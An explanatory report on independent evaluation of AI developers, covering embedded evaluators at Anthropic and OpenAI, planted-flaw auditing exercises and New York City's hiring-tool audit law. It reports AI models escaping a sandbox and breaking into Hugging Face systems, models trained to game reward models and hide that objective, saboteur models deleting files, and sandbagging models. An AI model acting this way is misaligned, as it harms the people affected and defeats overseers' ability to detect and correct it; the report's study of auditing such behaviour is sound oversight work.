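Government inspectors already work inside banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. US bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, which must give them the same access that regular employees get. Meat inspectors examine animals before slaughter and can stop production if they find a problem.

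The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to the one between banks and their examiners. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't pick its examiners, negotiate what they see or send them home. They work for the government and have a legal right of access. An AI developer can do all three unless a contract prevents it.

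Legal powers don't stop examiners from becoming too close to the companies they oversee, either. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners stationed at JPMorgan in 2012, but it asked no questions about the new model that halved the investment office's value-at-risk, an estimate of potential losses. US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised.

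The limits developers place on embedded evaluators also have precedents. Charnock and colleagues note that international nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within a facility, and that a country must approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. But inspectors checking a declared stock of nuclear material know roughly where it should be, whereas an evaluator looking for unknown problems at an AI company may not know what to ask to see.

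### The first embedded assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. Embedded reviewers have found weaknesses in companies' monitoring.

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For the next assessment, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour on site. The investigators planned to stay for two days but stayed for six.

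The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds each, the entries alone would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of computing credits and were often unreliable.

The investigation had two other limits that more time would not have fixed. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't recreate the situation, change one detail and see whether the model still attacked. They had to infer from records that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring worked. They also had no direct access to data from the relevant infrastructure, which might have given them an account of events to compare with the transcripts.

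Being on site did help. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. They could have done this by email, though Charnock and colleagues expect such exchanges to be easier in person, especially about sensitive material. But working in a developer's office does not guarantee deep access. The investigators could not run the model, which METR could do in its ordinary tests before release.

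### The September pledges and what followed

In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Accenture was Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or a government. Accenture is also the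 largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, and in August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but as the SEC long ago pointed out about auditors, the income matters much more to the people and office that earn it than to the firm as a whole. Every embedded evaluator depends on the developer operationally, because it can't do the work without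 the developer's systems.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will send six people for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.
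- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people or cheat on tasks.
- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to please a client that might buy it.

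OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR judged it much more restrictive than he had described, in a story that MPR News republished as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

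### What the agreements allow

The published terms differ a good deal, even between evaluators at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | METR takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic | Unclear | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| **Scope** | Models, safety practices and risk management | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert oversight, from training to internal use | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
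| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Less than METR has | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| **Control of the text** | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Narrower publication rights than METR | Apollo Research, in two public reports | Transluce |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Unclear | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
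| **Delay** | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| **Planned length** | Ongoing | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Early termination** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned in Transluce's announcement |

Early termination of assessments deserves more attention. A developer that has given up its veto over a report can achieve much the same result by ending the assessment before there is anything to report.

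OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. It has good reasons to check for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to keep out a reviewer with a reputation for being difficult. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This exposes OpenAI to criticism for refusing and gives readers some of the evidence they need to judge how thorough the work was.

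### The case for working inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. No test of the finished model would have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

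Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo Research, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and OpenAI was running them on its own systems.

Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can share sensitive material more safely on its own premises, where it controls the devices, than over the internet. This concern is realistic, since METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they saw nothing sensitive. An evaluator who already knows the developer's systems can also respond faster when something goes wrong. For these reasons, and because internal systems change constantly, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment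 with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### The case against closeness

Kalkar and colleagues object that embedding evaluators lets the developer largely decide what they examine, who does the work and what becomes public, and that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They warn that evaluators may be captured in two ways, by coming to serve the industry's interests or by coming to share its beliefs, including its view of which risks deserve attention. An evaluator who spends months inside a company that worries mostly about catastrophe may stop asking about ordinary harms to users.

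Embedding is also likely to add to the social ties with AI companies' staff that Gyges criticises at METR. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment. This is very useful for finding problems, but it also means that METR's staff will be writing critically about people who have treated them as colleagues for months. Pressure of this sort produced unconscious bias in the experiments on auditors.

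METR has given unusually direct evidence that relationships affect what an evaluator publishes. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, mostly without working on site. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that its work relies on good relationships with these companies, and that this affected several decisions:

- It let any company leave the exercise "silently" before approving the use of its private information.
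- It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to defend, because a customer or a legislator may want to know which company manages these risks worst. METR stands by its conclusions and says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability. Its openness counts in its favour, but it has described a mild version of what the critics fear, even though it takes no money from the companies.

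Disclosure and rotation are partial remedies. Disclosing evaluators' friendships and past jobs lets readers take them into account, though it does not make the evaluators less biased. Rotating evaluators, as in auditing, would weaken personal ties. But new evaluators take time to learn the developer's systems, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons for embedding them. Staggering the replacements, while keeping the same evaluation organisation, would preserve some of that knowledge.

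Cooling-off periods can protect a developer's secrets or an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues suggest using them to stop evaluators from going straight to a developer's competitors and taking secrets with them. This does nothing about an evaluator who hopes for a job with the developer itself. The KPMG case shows how much trouble that hope can cause, and the one-year rule for bank examiners is aimed at it. OpenAI's programme includes both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

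### The quarrel over publication

The pledges soon led to arguments about what evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues write, citing an October 2026 Reuters report, that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. They also cite doubts reported by TechCrunch in September about whether evaluators would have enough information and time to do good work.

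For its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had staff work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks from August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

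Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, using what METR explains was a right to redact any non-public information. In October, Anthropic described a much narrower right, limited to categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The study began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Future reports will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

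Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, again because it could help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

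Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so there is no sign that it was hiding a finding it disputed. Its reason for secrecy is also plausible, since a rival would probably want to know exactly how Anthropic sped up its research. But Anthropic treated a committee of legislators the same way as a rival, though they are very different audiences.

### When better access makes up for weaker reporting

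Embedding an evaluator could leave the public better or worse informed if it helps the evaluator find more flaws but makes it report a smaller share of them. In the earlier illustration, a skilled evaluator working from outside found 40% of serious flaws because it could not see half of them. If working inside made every flaw visible, the same evaluator would find 80%. It could then stay silent about half of its findings and the public would still learn of as many flaws as before.

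More generally, embedding informs the public better when:

**finding rate inside × reporting rate inside > finding rate outside × reporting rate outside**

If 30% of systems have a serious flaw, as before:

| Evaluator | Finds | Reports, once found | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 40% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Embedded | 80% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Embedded | 80% | 75% | 14.6% |
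| Embedded | 80% | 50% | 20.5% |
| Embedded | 80% | 25% | 25.5% |

An embedded evaluator can therefore lose quite a lot of candour and still serve the public better than an outsider would. But the table counts every serious flaw equally. An evaluator is likely to report minor embarrassments freely but hesitate over a finding that could stop a launch, so the missing quarter in the third row may consist of the most important flaws.

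The developer learns about every flaw the evaluator finds, whether or not the public does. Embedding an evaluator can therefore make a company's models safer without making its public claims easier to trust. It is reasonable to want this benefit from Goodfire, but it is not what people usually mean by independent evaluation.

### Terms that protect reporting

The most useful protection may be the right to say that a redaction mattered. Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are flawed, the embedded evaluator identifies 240 of them, and developers redact half of those findings. If readers can't tell that anything is missing, 880 reports look clean, and 180 of these (the 20.5% in the table) are about flawed systems.

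The evaluator could add a notice whenever a redaction affected its conclusions. Developers also redact for innocent reasons, so the notice would appear on some of the 760 reports where the evaluator found nothing wrong. If it appeared on a fifth of them, 608 clean reports would have no notice. Only 48 of those, or 7.9%, would be about flawed systems, the same share as if nobody had redacted anything. Almost half of the 272 reports with a notice would be about flawed systems, so readers would know which reports to distrust, even without knowing what the developer removed.

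METR held this right in its November study, and Apollo Research and Transluce have a version of it at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Notices that something important has been redacted would be much less useful if developers made such redactions in almost every report.

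If a company quietly leaves an assessment early, it produces no report to attach the notice to. Announcing each assessment at the start, as OpenAI's evaluators did, makes it obvious when no report follows.

Two of OpenAI's restrictions could still be serious drawbacks. One prevents Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it another way. This guards against misunderstandings and gossip, but conversations with staff are one of the main things outsiders lack, and an employee with a serious complaint is likely to say something the company would rather not confirm. Apollo Research may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

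Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The risks these models pose before release are a large part of the argument for embedding evaluators, so the restriction keeps some results from the public that it could get no other way.

Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints there directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route for serious or unresolved concerns, and would eventually send some of them to a government body. A board committee can make executives act, which gives the evaluator some of the influence that effective challenge requires, but the committee belongs to the organisation under evaluation. For the public to rely on findings it can't read, someone with no stake in the developer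 would have to read them too. Anthropic's refusal to the House of Commons committee suggests that developers won't readily volunteer this.

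## Planted flaws and repeated tests: measuring an evaluator's rigour directly

When a developer redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's report, outsiders can't follow the reasoning, but they can still see how well the evaluator does on a planted-flaw test, where the answers are known. Re-performance is a simpler check, in which a second party repeats an evaluation to see whether it gets the same result.

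### A model with a secret objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude a secret objective and asked four teams to work out what it was (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). The objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when that made Claude's answers worse for the user. Reward models are AI systems that stand in for human judges by scoring another model's answers during training.

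The training had three stages, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, who later repeated it on a model that anyone can download:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish.
2. They trained it to act on these biases in its answers.
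3. They trained it to keep the objective secret, even when someone tried hard to make it confess.

In the repeat, the researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage. The model exploited those too, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, rather than just learning a list of habits.

Three of the four teams received the original model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, all three teams with deeper access found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

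One technique was to make the model write the user's next message. Training had taught the model to keep its secret when it answered as an assistant, but in the user's role it sometimes gave the secret away. Only 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, so persistence mattered. An investigator would have had a 45% chance of seeing at least one revealing message in 50 samples and a 91% chance in 200.

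Researchers also examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into pieces people can try to interpret. Some of these pieces became active when the model was considering its objective.

### Access or skill?

The exercise seems to support giving evaluators deep access, since the team without it worked hard and found nothing. But only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The repeat adds some support, because simple methods that relied on the model's outputs failed there too.

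Access alone was not enough. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported a test in which an AI agent worked on the same problem. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect the model's internals, but it found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

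The best evidence on tools comes from a much larger set of flawed models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models for *AuditBench*, training each behaviour in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

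With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which wrote many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the text-continuation tool, and slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models that were hardest to audit. Some produced so much noise that the agent followed false leads. The agent also neglected useful tools, never using a basic version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the investigations where it had one.

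An evaluator can waste deep access in the same ways. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so success rates would probably be higher now. But when a developer announces how much access it has given an evaluator, people still don't know how well the evaluator used it.

### A rehearsal of a real audit

Anthropic has also tested the audit it carries out before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

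The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Readers of such audits therefore benefit from knowing whether a person read the raw records or only a summary.

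This test was easy in some respects. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and Bowman knew it was an exercise. He also co-wrote the paper and helps run the process he was checking, though the paper states its limitations openly.

### How many planted flaws are enough?

An evaluator can find a single planted flaw by luck, so a useful test needs several. Take the skilled and unskilled evaluators from the earlier illustration, who find 80% and 30% of flaws. If a test contains five flaws and each evaluator's chance of finding one doesn't depend on whether it found the others, the chance of finding exactly *k* is:

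**(number of ways to choose *k* flaws from 5) × *f*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)⁵⁻ᵏ**

where *f* is the evaluator's finding rate. For the skilled evaluator, the chances of finding three, four and five flaws are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so it finds at least three about 94% of the time. The unskilled evaluator does so about 16% of the time.

A pass mark of three would therefore wrongly fail 6% of skilled evaluators and wrongly pass 16% of unskilled ones. Changing the pass mark reduces one error at the expense of the other:

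| Flaws needed to pass, out of five | Skilled evaluators wrongly failed | Unskilled evaluators wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 47% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% |
| 4 | 26% | 3% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.2% |

Planting more flaws reduces both errors. With ten flaws and a pass mark of six, the test would wrongly fail about 3% of skilled evaluators and wrongly pass about 5% of unskilled ones.

The value of a pass also depends on how common skilled evaluators are. If half of all evaluators are skilled, 85% of those that pass the five-flaw test will be skilled. If only one in five is skilled, the figure drops to 59%.

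Some flaws are harder to find than others, so the choice of flaws can decide the result. In *AuditBench*, the agent using ordinary chat identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Given five separate flaws, it would find at least three of them over 99% of the time if all were as easy as the first, but only 12% of the time if all were as hard as the second.

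Repeating a test on the same flaw adds less information than it seems to. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It found 23 of the flaws in all three audits and missed the other in all three, so the researchers treated the results as 24 independent observations instead of 72.

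### False alarms

An evaluator could catch every planted flaw by reporting every possible flaw in every model. A fair test therefore has to include models with no planted flaw and count the false alarms.

Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra audit eight such models, and it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits. Someone who thought a model had a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and learned only that this auditor had reported a problem, should therefore raise the estimate to at most 33%. The details of the reports were more useful, since 68 of the 69 audits that found the planted flaw listed it first.

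Of the reported problems the researchers could check, 60% failed a check they had designed in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass. 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

People raise false alarms too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a test in which the UK AI Security Institute mixed harmless decoys with models that deliberately underperformed. Its investigators classified one of five models correctly, and two after they got more access. This is no better than guessing, though five models give only a very rough measure.

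### Repeating Meta's hacking tests

Re-performance compares new results with those of the original evaluation, so nobody has to plant a flaw. In April 2024 Meta published a set of security tests, some of which measured whether AI models could exploit weaknesses in short computer programs. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models needed further work to become proficient at this.

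Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated some of the tests. They thought Meta's method was unrealistically hard. Meta gave a model the whole program and asked for an answer without letting it write out any reasoning first. Glazunov and Brand let models reason, run code, examine the program as it ran, and make several attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo improved enormously on the buffer overflow tests, which involve putting more data into a program's memory than it has room for. Its score in Meta's paper was 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand obtained these scores:

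| | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's method | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Zero's method | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row shows that Meta had not made a mistake in scoring, and that extra attempts alone made only a modest difference. Most of the improvement came from letting the model work more as a human expert would. If Glazunov and Brand had only repeated Meta's method, they would have confirmed a low score that greatly understated what the model could do. A second evaluator can repeat the first one's method to check whether it was followed correctly, but has to change the method to find out whether it was any good.

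They also found an error in the other direction. On a set of tests that involved crashing programs, they raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.76, then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. After they removed the weakness, the score fell to 0.55.

Google competes with Meta, so a test of organisational separation would have counted against Glazunov and Brand. But Meta had published its tests, so anyone who suspected the two researchers of bias could run the same comparison. Repeating a comparison is much harder when the tests are secret or the model is unreleased.

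Meta's broad conclusion held up better than its scores. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they would be much use to security researchers. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch project, agreed that the model wasn't dangerous but thought Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong".

Stein-Perlman gives other examples of weak elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models on some tests of AI research ability, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar test, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

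### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Finding planted flaws may be poor evidence that an evaluator can find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge in *AuditBench* that narrow training on one behaviour may leave obvious traces, which would make their models easier to audit than a model whose faults developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools for explaining models' behaviour, also says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

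The way a flaw is planted strongly affects how easily auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases, including some about race and gender. Auditors did much better on models that were more likely to mention the bias in their own reasoning. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the training method had a large effect. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model in *AuditBench* and 22.2% on the hardest.

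A planted flaw sometimes barely shows in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models for their planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and much more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so an evaluator who reported nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right. The 13 seem to come from a smaller set of models than the one used for the main *AuditBench* results.

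Testers can address this last problem by checking that a flaw shows up before they use it. They can also plant flaws in several different ways, as *AuditBench* does, or use real ones. A developer could give an evaluator an old model whose faults emerged only after release, or hide records of a past incident among ordinary ones, provided the evaluator had not already heard about it.

If planted flaws are generally easier to find than natural ones, failing the test is more informative than passing it, because an evaluator that can't find an easy flaw is unlikely to find a subtle one.

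### Training for the test

Evaluators can also get better at finding planted flaws without getting better at evaluation. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program to look for the three kinds of flaw they had planted, and it found all 24 flaws. It would probably have been little use for finding a fourth kind. They had also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report, so its 96% success rate may not apply to kinds of flaw it hasn't been told to look for.

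Anthropic developed its investigating agent partly on the same hidden-objective exercise it used to score the agent, and warned that this might make the results unrepresentative. The problem is worse for human investigators, because they can't retake a test once they know the answer.

The remedy is to keep making new flaws and keep them secret. The original hidden objective took Anthropic several months to plant, though *AuditBench* suggests that simpler flaws can now be produced in bulk with fairly little effort.

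### Skill without candour

It was easy to be candid in all of these exercises, because the aim was to find the planted flaws and nobody lost a client by reporting one. An announced test therefore measures how much an evaluator can find when it tries its best, but not whether it would report the same finding to a developer that pays it or controls its access.

In a blind test, the evaluator thinks the flawed system is a real one, so the result depends on its candour as well as its skill. For the four evaluators in the earlier illustration, the chance of passing a five-flaw test with a pass mark of three would be:

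| Invented evaluator | Announced test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and candid | 94% | 94% |
| Skilled but often silent | 94% | 32% |
| Unskilled but candid | 16% | 16% |
| Unskilled and often silent | 16% | 3% |

(This assumes that the often-silent evaluators report everything in an announced test and half of what they find in a blind one.)

An announced test can't tell the first two evaluators apart. Gujarat's pollution auditors were an example of this problem, since the same firms reported more honestly at some plants than at others. Evaluators may also work harder when they know someone is watching, as KPMG did on the audits it knew inspectors would choose.

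### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have used both kinds of test. Analysts routinely take proficiency tests on samples with known answers, but they usually know they are being tested and may take extra care. In a blind test, someone slips the sample into the laboratory's ordinary work.

In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, began testing its analysts with made-up evidence. Its quality staff prepare drugs, firearms, fingerprints and other evidence for imaginary cases and submit it as if it were real. The centre reported submitting 973 samples by the end of 2018. Analysts completed work on 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

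A working laboratory can disguise tests well enough to fool its analysts about 95% of the time. It is therefore practical to measure the analysts' accuracy under ordinary conditions, although these figures don't measure it. A blind sample also passes through the whole laboratory, so it can expose a mislabelled container or a lost file as well as a wrong analysis.

The staff who prepare the samples work for the laboratory they are testing. As with a bank's model validators, outsiders need some way to check that these staff choose difficult cases and report the failures.

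### Could anyone test AI evaluators blind?

Provided nobody tipped off the evaluator, a blind test would remove the extra effort and easy candour that come with knowing about the test. It would also prevent last-minute practice, though evaluators might gradually learn what sort of flaws the testers tend to plant. It would not make planted flaws more natural, yet they would need to be more realistic than in an announced test, because an odd one might reveal the test.

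AI evaluators are harder to test secretly than forensic analysts because they examine a few well-known models instead of hundreds of anonymous samples. An embedded evaluator might also see from the training records that someone had altered the model. Examining an altered model would use up scarce testing time, and if the evaluator published an alarming report before learning of the test, the public might believe the report.

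Planting the flaw in the evidence would often be easier. A developer could change a figure in a draft risk report, leave out an inconvenient survey answer, or add an invented incident to a large set of transcripts, then reveal the change before the evaluator published anything. One review could contain several such errors, which matters because METR published only four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in about a year. At that rate, planting one flaw in every tenth review would take decades to produce a useful result.

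Secret tests could damage the trust between a developer and an evaluator, particularly if the evaluator had relied on the developer to be truthful. The two parties could agree in advance that tests would happen, without saying when. Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and the check still worked.

The developer would have to help set up a test, but it shouldn't choose the flaws alone. It could discredit a strict evaluator by planting flaws that were almost impossible to find, or promote a lenient one by planting obvious flaws or warning it that a test was coming.

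## Laws and standards for AI auditors, and the results in New York City

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since July 2023. The law covers tools that employers use to screen job applicants, and these tools are much easier to test than a leading language model. Researchers and state officials have since examined how well the law works, and their findings help to assess the laws on AI auditors that Illinois and California passed in 2026.

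### New York's definition of independence

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer that uses a screening tool must have it audited every year, post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool.

The detail is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". It does not count as independent if it:

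- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them.

This definition sets only a few structural conditions. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can take a job with the vendor the day after finishing the audit, whereas an accountant would often have to wait a year before joining a client. The definition also requires no particular skills or qualifications.

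### What an audit must contain

The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. The result for each group is an impact ratio:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

In the department's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.84. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

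When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not reflect who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

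The auditor doesn't have to check how the tool treats older or disabled applicants, or how well it predicts job performance.

### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University tried to find these audits as a job applicant might. For the study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), they checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and 11 employers had both.

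Nobody can say how many of the employers with missing audits were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when a missing audit could mean either that the employer violated the law or that it didn't need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

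The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many, perhaps most, tools on the market would do worse. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone who sues them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for not complying, but a lawsuit can cost much more.

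A larger collection of audits makes the selection look less extreme. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so some employers publish unflattering results. However, a single audit can include more than 20 ratios, many of them for small groups, so one low figure can easily arise by chance. Employers probably hide some bad results, but it is unclear how many.

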